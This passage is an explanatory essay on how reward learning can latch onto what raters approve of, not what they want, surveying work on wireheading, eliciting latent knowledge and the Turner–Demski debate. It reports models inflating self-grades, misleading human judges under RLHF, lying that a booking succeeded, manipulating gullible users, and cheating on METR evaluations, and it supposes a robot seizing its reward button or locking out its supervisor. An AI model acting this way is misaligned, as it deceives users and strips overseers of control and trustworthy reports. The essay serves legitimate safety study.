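Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every detail of a long computer session. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs by a few features that matter to the rater. In their code example the features are security vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. Suppose she values them at −4, −2, 1 and 3. Her rating of a block of code is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present:

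| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that she missed. A learner can recover the values of the other three features from blocks A to D, but the value of a vulnerability is multiplied by zero in each of them, so it could be −4 or +100. A system trained on +100 would fill its code with vulnerabilities. Adding block E, where she notices the vulnerability, shows that the value is −4, because −1 − 3 = −4. The learner can then correct her rating of block D from 3 to −1.

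The correction requires the learner to have information that she noticed the flaw in E and missed it in D. A learner that could detect both flaws, and assumed she had too, would treat D and E as identical blocks rated 3 and −1. It would average the ratings to 1 and value a vulnerability at −2. If she missed nineteen flaws for each one she noticed, the estimated value would shrink to −0.2.

Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the reward for everything the system might do if the rater's beliefs about the examples are varied enough. The true features of each possible behaviour must equal some weighted sum of those beliefs. They also show that the learner can use a different belief model if it can represent whatever the true model can and still leaves no ties. These two requirements tend to conflict, since a more flexible model tends to leave more ties. Lang and Forré suggest building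 such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

### Asking about the doubtful cases

Block E settles the value of a vulnerability, but such cases may be rare. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how rarity limits learning. The working paper compares two worlds whose reward functions differ only in a fraction α of situations. In those hard situations each rating departs from a coin toss by ε, and everywhere else ratings carry no information. If acting on the wrong world's reward function costs γ, then after n ratings any learner's expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

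(γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small.

The proposed remedy is to flag the hard situations, ask people only about those, and follow the majority. If one situation in twenty is hard and ratings there split 60 to 40, about 230 ratings bring the expected loss below 1 per cent of γ. Flagging saves people's time, but finding 230 hard situations still means going through about 4,600.

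The bound is less relevant to biased raters than Gaikwad suggests. The paper assumes that ratings favour the truly better action 60 per cent of the time in one world and 40 per cent in the other. But the better action also differs between the worlds, so if there are only two actions, raters favour the same one 60 per cent of the time in both, and no number of ratings could tell the worlds apart. The formula is correct if the ratings favour different actions in the two worlds, but then they are only weak evidence and not misleading. For a rater with a settled false belief, a flag helps only if it prompts something other than another rating from her, such as an inspection of the floor. The paper plans simulations but reports no results.

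### Ratings with no preference behind them

All of these methods assume that a rater has some stable view for the learner to recover. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption often fails for questions about values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently months later. People also form preferences on the spot, and respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate than to a 10 per cent death rate. Raters with firm views may still be judging different things, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

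Ghafouri and colleagues tested the consistency of raters in two collections of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on which raters are counted, but the remaining raters may still be wrong. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, repeating questions can't detect a rater who always reads "helpful" in an unintended way.

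Random answers alone do limited damage in the Boltzmann model. If 40 per cent of raters toss a coin and the others prefer A nine times out of ten, A wins 74 per cent of comparisons. The estimated reward gap falls from 2.2 to about 1, but A still has the higher reward. Answers that vary with wording or order are worse, because the reward model can learn to reward the wording. The inconsistency Ghafouri and colleagues found was of this more harmful kind, because it was biased in particular directions.

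They accept that many comparisons reflect real preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They also think it defensible to train on weak preferences, such as that of a rater who picks A in three contexts out of four. They recommend including repeated and reworded questions in the data so that researchers can tell a weak preference from none at all.

### Is a rough model of people good enough?

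An approximate model of people may be enough to infer what they want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that if the ratings would leave no ties under the correct belief model, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The loss from acting on that reward is then also limited, even for a policy that optimises it fully.

The error in the belief model can be larger when the rater's beliefs separate the features more clearly. The supervisor of the coding system values a vulnerability at −4 and valid code at 3. If she sees a flaw clearly, at strength 1, and the learner assumes 1.1, it infers −3.6. If the flaw only makes her slightly uneasy, at strength 0.1, she rates the code 2.6. A learner that assumes 0.2 then infers −0.4 / 0.2 = −2, half the true value, though the error in the belief model is still 0.1. If she notices nothing, the theorem doesn't apply, and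 the paper includes a case where some reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than pleasing the rater.

A rough model of people therefore seems good enough for a robot that works where it was trained, for people who usually notice what matters to them. It is much less reassuring for a capable system whose work people can barely follow. Reward models' success at predicting ratings doesn't remove this concern, because Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who can predict everything a person does and still can't tell what she wants. Designers could let the system learn its model of people from further feedback, but it would need assumptions to interpret that feedback too.

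## Can feedback rule out the wrong interpretation?

Ratings may not help a robot choose between the intended interpretation and the feedback interpretation, however many it collects. Abram Demski gives a general reason, which is that an accurate model of the process producing the ratings will predict them at least as well as any other model of similar competence. Here, the process is a supervisor looking at the floor, forming an opinion and pressing a button. A robot that takes "good" to mean whatever this process scores highly can have such a model, so its misreading never makes its predictions worse.

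Demski first made the claim in passing, and a reader asked whether it was a result or something he strongly believed. He replied that he had looked for a citation and found none, and gave the argument instead. He thinks the argument covers manipulation as well as tampering. A system that equates what people want with the feedback they give is wrong about people, but it still predicts well, because manipulated people do give the feedback it predicts.

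### The odds after a hundred ratings

A Bayesian learner compares two hypotheses by their odds, and each new batch of ratings changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × P(ratings | first hypothesis) / P(ratings | second hypothesis)

Suppose the cleaning robot considers two hypotheses. Under "clean", the floor should be clean, and the supervisor rates it on whether it is, with random errors in 2 per cent of cases. Under "looks clean", the floor should look clean to her, and she rates it on whether it does, with the same error rate. The designers set the robot's initial odds at 110 to 1 in favour of "clean".

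For the first hundred rounds, every clean floor looks clean and every dirty floor looks dirty. Each rating is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the odds don't change. Then the robot sweeps some dirt under the rug and the supervisor praises the result. This praise has a probability of 98 per cent under "looks clean" and 2 per cent under "clean", a ratio of 49 to 1.

| Evidence so far | Odds of "clean" to "looks clean" |
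|---|---|
| None | 110 to 1 |
| 100 ratings on which the two agree | 110 to 1 |
| The same, and 1 rating that praises hidden dirt | 2.2 to 1 |
| The same, and 2 such ratings | 1 to 22 |
| The same, and 5 such ratings | 1 to 2.6 million |

Two careless inspections are enough to reverse the head start the designers gave the right interpretation, and after five it no longer matters. The supervisor is sincere throughout, but she doesn't look under the rug.

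Demski's claim holds on average, and not for every single rating. If q(r) is the actual probability of rating r and p(r) is the probability that some model gives it, then

Σ q(r) × log q(r) ≥ Σ q(r) × log p(r)

with equality only if the model has every probability right. A run of slips can favour a wrong model for a while, but in the long run nothing beats the truth about where the ratings come from.

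This doesn't mean that the robot has to settle on the feedback interpretation. It could also consider a third hypothesis, "clean, but the rater misses hidden dirt", which agrees with "clean" about what the robot should do and with "looks clean" about what the supervisor will praise. Both this hypothesis and "looks clean" give each of the five ratings a probability of 98 per cent, so the ratings can't separate them, and the robot will keep whatever odds it started with. If it started out thinking the third hypothesis five times as probable as "looks clean", it will still think so after a million ratings.

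The prior therefore decides between them. Demski makes the same point about norms in general, arguing that a Bayesian learner can manage without a gold standard if it has the right prior. A preference for simple hypotheses might favour the wrong one. To predict the ratings, "looks clean" needs a model of what the supervisor sees and concludes. The rival hypothesis, on which the real floor is what matters, needs that model plus something that picks out the real floor. If this takes three extra bits, a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit favours "looks clean" by 8 to 1, and no rating will change that ratio. The addition may take few bits, though, because a good model of someone's opinions about floors has to represent floors anyway.

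Better ratings rule out only some wrong interpretations. If the supervisor starts lifting the rug, a robot that equated "good" with her first impression will predict her ratings badly and have to revise its interpretation. But it could then equate "good" with "what she believes after lifting the rug", which accurately describes the new rating process and fits the new ratings just as well as the old description fitted the old ones. Designers could also show the robot examples of rigged reward circuits marked as bad, but Demski observes that these would still leave it free to manipulate people. He thinks this gap is easier to notice once someone has tried to write down what the robot is supposed to learn.

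### The message and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Such an agent can never distinguish a message from what it refers to. If people send it a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

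In a distal model, reward depends on the state of affairs that people care about, while in a proximal model it depends on the physical device that delivers the reward. Michael Cohen illustrates the difference with a program that plays chess. In the distal model, the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. In the proximal model, the world is the earth, where a computer is simulating chess games, and reward comes from the memory cell that records who won.

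*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) had already raised the problem for an agent that works inside a sealed box and maximizes only the current episode's reward. The agent's world model becomes almost perfectly accurate about the consequences of the actions it takes. But the agent might still be unsure whether it receives the reward that the operator enters or the reward that the computer has stored. These differ only if something tampers with the computer's memory, so if the agent has never tried that, its experience doesn't favour either answer.

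An agent that can act doesn't have to wait for such evidence. The cleaning robot could leave the floor dirty for one round and press the button itself. The distal model predicts no reward, while the proximal model predicts full reward. If the button works, the reward arrives and rules out the distal model. The test can't rule out the proximal model instead, because the reward really does come from the button.

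Whether the robot would bother to run this test depends on how far ahead it plans. Let p be its probability for the proximal model, r its average reward for honest cleaning, N the number of rounds it cares about, and 1 the reward for a press. Testing in the first round pays if

p > r / (N − (N − 1) × r)

If honest cleaning earns 0.9 a round, a robot that considers only one round will try the button only if it assigns the proximal model a probability above 90 per cent. With ten rounds left the threshold is 47 per cent, and with a thousand it is 0.9 per cent, so a far-sighted robot will test the proximal model even when it thinks the model is almost certainly false.

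The argument of Cohen and colleagues rests on six numbered assumptions. Each could fail for some kinds of agent:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It might understand where reward comes from without wanting reward |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | A quantilizer, or an agent that training keeps close to human behaviour, might not |
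| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever seen chess positions might have one |
| 4. Testing one model against the other costs little | The test is expensive for an agent that looks only a few steps ahead |
| 5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it | Sealing the agent and its operator in a room might supply such a reason |
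| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win | Agents might never become that much more capable than people |

The third assumption is the most relevant to the tie between the robot's hypotheses, because it is a claim about priors. Cohen grants that it probably fails for the chess program, since a chessboard is much simpler to describe than the earth with a computer on it. He doesn't expect this to protect agents that do useful work in the physical world, because they need a model of that world, probably trained in advance, and the reward device is one more object in it. Using deliberately optimistic figures, he gave a 3 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least nine in ten of the very advanced agents built by people who take no steps to avoid the problem. This is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has measured such a bias in agents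 of this kind.

Cohen's critics mostly attack the first assumption because, he thinks, it already implies that the agent will deliberately work out how to get reward. He later regretted that his wording didn't make this clear.

### Two theorems about honest answers

A narrower version of the problem allows proofs. Suppose the robot only answers the question "is the floor clean?" and the supervisor marks the answer right or wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask when this kind of training produces a system that reports what it believes, including about things the people asking can't observe. Alignment researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

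An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer that the system itself considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers, but they can only reward answers that an evaluator believes to be true.

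A system that always gives the answer the evaluator believes is an evaluation simulator, which is the feedback interpretation applied to answering questions. The first theorem, numbered 5.1, concerns evaluators who make mistakes that a system can learn to predict. Let Y be the truth and E the answer that the evaluator will count as correct. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes in some training situation,

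the most probable value of E ≠ the most probable value of Y

In that case, every system that performs optimally in training is dishonest. Reward depends on matching E, so the optimal answer is the most probable value of E, but a system this capable infers that this answer is probably false.

Suppose the robot's sensors show dirt under the rug, and the supervisor overlooks such dirt 40 per cent of the time. She then marks "dirty" as correct 60 per cent of the time, so the robot still does best by answering honestly. But suppose the 40 per cent is an average of 10 per cent in the mornings and 70 per cent in the evenings. A robot that can see the clock then gets the most correct marks by answering "dirty" in the morning and "clean" in the evening. An error rate that is harmless for a simple robot can therefore teach a more observant one to answer falsely.

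Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who never make a mistake during training. It has three conditions:

- The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess about the truth.
- That guess is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- As far as the developers know, their training method may return any system that performs optimally in training.

The method may then return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a goal that rewards the most probable truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same answers satisfy both goals throughout training. A system that always pursues agreement therefore passes every test, but gives wrong answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer who correctly labels code as sound or faulty. When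 the model later meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, its training has not determined whether it should predict the correct label or the one the engineer would give.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third condition, that developers have no grounds for thinking their method favors honest systems over simulators. Given that, it isn't very surprising that they can't exclude simulators. The proof also shows that simulators with perfect training records exist, so better scores won't reveal them. It doesn't show how often training produces one, so "may" could mean one run in a million or nearly every run.

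The theorems leave several possibilities open. Developers might show that their learning algorithm favours honest systems, or they might base feedback on what happens inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. An evaluator does no harm if its mistakes stay unpredictable. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that an answer affects nothing except its own mark, so it doesn't cover a robot that persuades the supervisor that the floor is clean. Both theorems assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which is a generous assumption when the system is much more capable than its developers.

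Friedl and colleagues contrast their problem with auction design. An auctioneer can get a bidder to reveal what a painting is worth to him because the winner receives the painting. A trained model usually gets nothing for an honest answer once people are using it, so training has to leave it with a disposition to be honest that persists without reward. The main objection to Demski also concerns what disposition training leaves behind.

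### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the way Demski and others set up the wireheading problem. He argues that reward is not the optimization target. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so it can shape an agent without making it want reward. Dewey had written that reinforcement learners maximise reward by definition, but Turner thinks this is false of trained agents in general.

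Turner thinks an agent's values consist of many learned influences on its decisions, which he calls shards. Each shard is active in the kinds of situations that formed it. He would ask which sequence of rewards strengthens the shards people want, and he is confident that skilful RLHF can strengthen them. He sees no need for a framework that stops the agent from "maximizing the quotation of our values".

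Demski agreed with Turner about Dewey. He replied that it isn't true by definition that agents seek reward, and that it is a mistake to explain wireheading that way. In his view, the problem is that no reward penalises a model that has made the wireheading mistake more than a model that hasn't. He also wanted to separate a theory of what the system should learn from an account of how training will teach it, and Turner seemed to him to be playing down the theory in favour of the account of training.

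Turner answered that avoiding wireheading probably depends more on when designers reward something than on what they reward. Suppose an agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows that a training process exists. When it later learns about the process, making diamonds already earns it the reward, so further updates would barely strengthen a new motive to do well in training.

To see what this would take, suppose the robot predicts a plan's rating by adding the weights of two features: "the floor will be clean" and "the supervisor will approve". Both weights start at 0, and a good rating counts as 1. After each round, the weight of every feature that was present shifts slightly to reduce the error.

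| What happens in training | Final weight on "clean" | Final weight on "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't represent approval until it already values clean floors | 1 | 0 |
| The robot can represent both from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either of the above, followed by many rounds in which the supervisor praises some clean floors and some with hidden dirt | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, as in Turner's account, the weight on "clean" has reached 1 by the time the robot can think about approval. Its predictions are then exactly right, so there is no error to correct and the weight on "approve" stays at 0. In the second row, the two features share the weight. In the third, praise for hidden dirt raises the weight on "approve". The robot then predicts too high a rating for floors that really are clean, and correcting this error lowers the weight on "clean". The weights stop changing only when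 "approve" predicts every rating by itself, so learning "clean" first makes no lasting difference.

Demski's reply in effect favors the second row, though with low confidence. He drew on a theory in which a large neural network changes so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model. In that case, all the hypotheses are present from the beginning, and the order in which evidence arrives matters little. He thought this might be truer of language models than of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He also accepted that designers might avoid some failures by fixing certain values early, before a system is sophisticated enough to simulate its own training, but he had trouble imagining powerful tools for doing so.

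Turner thought the reply proved too much. An agent that cares about diamonds might find out about its training and set its own learning rate to zero, after which no update could make it care about the training process. The third row has a similar gap, because it needs rounds in which the robot hides dirt and wins praise. A robot that already wants clean floors doesn't hide dirt, so it may never be praised for hiding it. A Bayesian learner that passively receives evidence doesn't have this protection.

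They disagreed about what a motive is. Demski describes the learner as holding hypotheses about where reward comes from, so the hypotheses that predict reward better gain influence. Turner doesn't think an agent's motives are predictions of reward. He thinks it makes sense to ask which influences inside the agent made the rewarded action more likely, but not which of its motives best predicts the reward. Demski said he was confused by this, and guessed Turner meant that present systems don't model the process that rewards them. If Turner is right, the theorem about accurate models is still true but is little help in predicting what a trained agent will want. The toy calculation would also be misleading, because it treats motives as parts of a prediction.

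Cohen has argued, against Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope, that an agent that earns high reward across many unfamiliar tasks must be able to pursue reward deliberately. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each fifty times, an agent has to find out what raises the score and then do that. Cohen expects such an agent to find that pursuing reward works elsewhere too. Turner and Pope replied that the agent could do what people do, starting with a sense of what counts as success in a game and refining it during play.

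One reader compared such an agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation. The monk declines them because they would change what he wants, which is also why Hibbard declines methamphetamine. He has the right hypothesis about where his reward comes from without making reward his goal. Cohen's example shows that a versatile agent must be able to model reward, but Cohen doesn't give enough support for the step from modeling reward to wanting it in general.

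The monk's reasoning isn't entirely comforting either. Pope has remarked that an AI would probably want to control its reward button even if it didn't care about reward, to prevent updates that would change its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A robot that loves clean floors might lock the supervisor out for the same reason that the rock gatherer avoids its user. The supervisor would then lose control of the button even though the robot wasn't wireheading.

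### Reward as an editor

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would resemble the human brain, takes an intermediate view. In his account, the agent chooses plans with its current value function, which is roughly a messy utility function. The reward function occasionally edits the value function, as if from outside. If the agent does something terrible, a subroutine finds whatever was motivating the agent at that moment and makes it less attractive in future.

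This kind of agent resembles Dewey's observation-utility agent and has no automatic reason to wirehead. It may still come to want reward for its own sake if the edits happen to push its values that way. Byrnes compares this to people, only some of whom are hedonists. He also accepts that the agent may have a reason to subvert the editor.

Demski found this reasonable, but he called the result "a big mess" because it is still hard to see what evidence would ever rule out the wireheading hypothesis. The editor can respond only to what it detects. If it raises the value of whatever motivated the robot when the supervisor was pleased, it can't distinguish a love of clean floors from a love of pleased supervisors, since both were active at the time. Demski added that he would hesitate to make reward the only kind of feedback. He would call a value function aligned if its predictions were reliably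 good, meaning never catastrophically wrong, or only with very low probability. Good predictions on average wouldn't be enough. Byrnes sympathised with Demski's wish for richer feedback but didn't know how to implement it.

Byrnes suggested an alternative that doesn't need as accurate a value function. The agent could do nothing whenever its best available plan has a negative expected value, so it never has to pick the least bad option. The value function could then be quite wrong in other ways, as long as it reliably gave every catastrophic plan a negative value. This wouldn't suit urgent work, and he admitted that it would need an unrealistically good detector that never missed a catastrophe.

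In 2025 Byrnes applied his account to the kind of agent that the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect to be built. This agent would learn continually from experience and get nearly all its tendencies from reward. Byrnes argued that the dispute over whether such an agent explicitly thinks about reward matters less than it seems. The agent may behave like a sociopath because it is calculating its reward or because ruthless behaviour has come to seem right and proper to it, but people who deal with it will see the same result either way.

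Continual learning also weakens the defence from training order. A system that stops learning before release may keep a harmless habit that nobody tested, but an agent that goes on learning gets feedback on each new thing it tries, so an unfamiliar situation doesn't stay unfamiliar for long. For the cleaning robot, the case in the third row of the table will eventually occur: some dirt ends up under the rug, the supervisor praises the floor, and the robot learns from that praise. Byrnes allows for two exceptions, actions that can't be undone and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Turner's diamond lover relies on the second.

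Byrnes limits the argument to agents of this type. Today's language models get most of their tendencies from imitating text, with reinforcement learning added later, and he thinks the difference has many implications.

Human brains plausibly learn from reward, so people seem like a natural test case. One reader remarked that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel as if she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that some mixture of learning methods can produce a mind that turns down a fake success. Another reader described a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death rather than give up a secret. Byrnes replied that the prisoner may still be following his rewards, since people have an innate drive to be liked and admired, and loyalty satisfies it. If social approval counts as a reward, the prisoner's choice is consistent both with pursuing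 reward and with caring about something else, so we can't use it to decide between them.

### What evidence would decide

Demski's claim about prediction follows from the mathematics, so no experiment will overturn it. But we don't yet know whether trained networks acquire the motives that best predict their ratings. Researchers can study this in cases where they know the truth and the rater doesn't, for instance by putting dirt under the rug themselves.

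Such a setup could test the point on which Turner and Demski disagree. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same ratings, telling one at the start how the ratings come about and the other only at the end. If Turner is right, the second copy should more often keep cleaning under the rug. If the network behaves as Demski suspects, the two should hardly differ. Testing Byrnes's argument would require a longer run, in which the raters keep making predictable mistakes after the model has learned to value clean floors. His account implies that the good motive will wear away unless the model avoids the situations where the mistakes occur.

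Repeating the training many times, with flawless raters and different random starting points, would give an estimate of how often the possible outcome in Theorem 5.2 occurs. If training nearly always produced the honest system, developers would have some evidence about the prior that breaks the tie, at least for that kind of model and task. They would still have to assume that the same bias holds for questions where no experimenter knows the answer.

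A robot might seize its own button because it wants button presses, or because it wants clean floors and is protecting that goal from the supervisor's edits, so the seizure alone doesn't show which it wants. Its later behavior is more informative. A robot that wanted the presses has no more reason to sweep, except perhaps to avoid suspicion, while one that wanted clean floors will keep sweeping, even behind the cupboard where the supervisor can't see.

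## Which interpretation do trained language models adopt?

When every example fits two readings, the learner's bias decides between them. Researchers can measure that bias by giving a model such examples and then testing it on cases where the two readings lead to different choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models from Google, OpenAI and Meta this way in *Deep Value Benchmark*. Each model saw a list of one user's choices between pairs of AI tools. The user always picked the tool that combined a certain value with a certain surface feature. In one list, the user preferred tools that avoid harming people and adapt to their user over tools that correct past errors and never adapt.

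The test question swapped the surface features. The model had to predict whether the same user would pick a tool that avoids harm but never adapts, or one that corrects errors and adapts. The first answer follows the value and the second follows the surface feature, so random guessing would follow the value half the time. The models followed the value in only 30 per cent of about 105,000 answers. All nine scored below chance, from 23 per cent (GPT-4.1 mini) to 40 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Larger models did no better. The smaller model followed the value more often in three of five comparisons between models from the same family, and the average difference was 7 percentage points.

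Showing a model forty choices instead of about five changed the rate by at most one percentage point, as expected when every choice fits both readings equally well. Telling models to go by the value raised the rate to 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, perhaps because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. The models matched tools to values accurately when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have had trouble inferring which value explained a pattern of choices.

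These results weaken the hope that language models lean towards the intended interpretation by default. They don't show that models lean towards the feedback interpretation either, because a preference for adaptable tools isn't a theory about how ratings are produced. The models learned from examples in a prompt, without any reward, and the newest dates from April 2025. Ashkinaze and colleagues also accept that the value isn't always the better guess. It's unclear how well people would do. Volunteers predicted the user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but they already knew the user's value, and the surface features hadn't been swapped.

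### Models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have models assess their own work during training, which can give a model influence over its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested an extreme version of this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic or summarised news articles in one sentence. They trained under three conditions:

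| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | How good the answer is |
| Honest | Yes | How good the answer is |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

We can predict what should happen in the third condition by calculating how much reward the model gives up by being honest. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most r per step. A top grade is always available and earns 1, so the model gives up at least 1 − r on each honest step. If its summaries deserve 0.2, it gives up 0.8 each time it grades one honestly.

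The models behaved much as predicted. When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, the gap shrank to about 0.55 for summaries and to zero or less for the other two tasks.

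Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed much of the inflation, in line with the designs that separate feedback from action. Some of the remaining gap may come from how Africa and Ting scored the summaries. They used ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. A decent summary may share little of that wording, so a model that gave it 0.75 would look overconfident.

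These models did wirehead, but the experiment is weak evidence about what they wanted. The learning rule made an output more likely whenever a higher reward than usual followed it, and a top grade always brought the highest reward. The answer had no effect on the reward, so nothing in training encouraged a good one. (Mistral-7B nevertheless kept getting about three quarters of the arithmetic right while it inflated its grades.)

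In an even simpler case, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models on a deliberately fake reward and counted the answers that contained the word "absolutely". Models that reason before answering exploited the reward sooner than models that don't, but both kinds ended up close to the maximum. We can explain why a model puts "absolutely" in nearly every answer without supposing that it wants reward or even knows about it.

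### Raters who can be fooled

Ratings from people are harder to exploit than a fake reward, because people can reject an obviously bad answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examines whether ordinary RLHF improves a model's work or only makes it more convincing. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

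After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the outputs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could compare the judges' approval with correctness. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that a judge accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
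|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | From 42.9% to 58.5% | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | From 40.8% to 48.2% | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | From 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests a judge would try but failed others. Wen and colleagues had encouraged this by rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

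This behaviour fits the feedback interpretation, but it doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tested them with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly identified sabotage by a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. They may have represented the deception in a way the probe couldn't detect, or training may simply have favoured arguments that tired readers accept, without any deception.

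Users differ in what they will approve, and a model can learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-tuned model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from users simulated by another language model. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage self-destructive wishes. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model initially behaved well in nearly every scenario.

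Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated therapy users hard to manipulate. Background notes described a small minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while it treated everyone else properly. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

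Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

After the model had learned feedback tampering, Williams and colleagues let it write private reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done in training. Some of this reasoning was consistent with a strategy for manipulating users, but most of it was a strained justification of what training had rewarded. The tampering therefore looks more like a set of rationalized habits than a plan to collect good ratings, which is closer to Turner's account of reward than to Demski's. The simulated users limit what we can conclude.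 Some were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and, unlike real users, some came with text saying that they were easy to convince.

### Looking for the scorer

More capable models also exploit scores, and the methods they use are more elaborate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

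| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. But the spread among them shows that the model's apparent success on the longer tasks came largely from actions the instructions prohibited, so a developer who rewarded every passing score would have rewarded a good deal of cheating.

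The cheating also took more understanding of the scoring than adding a favoured word does. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. But METR set out mainly to test capability, and it notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. A model could have learned that looking for hidden tests usually works, without caring about the score on every task.

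METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, and less in stealing answers.

(METR's June evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the published account. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

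### Reasoning about reward

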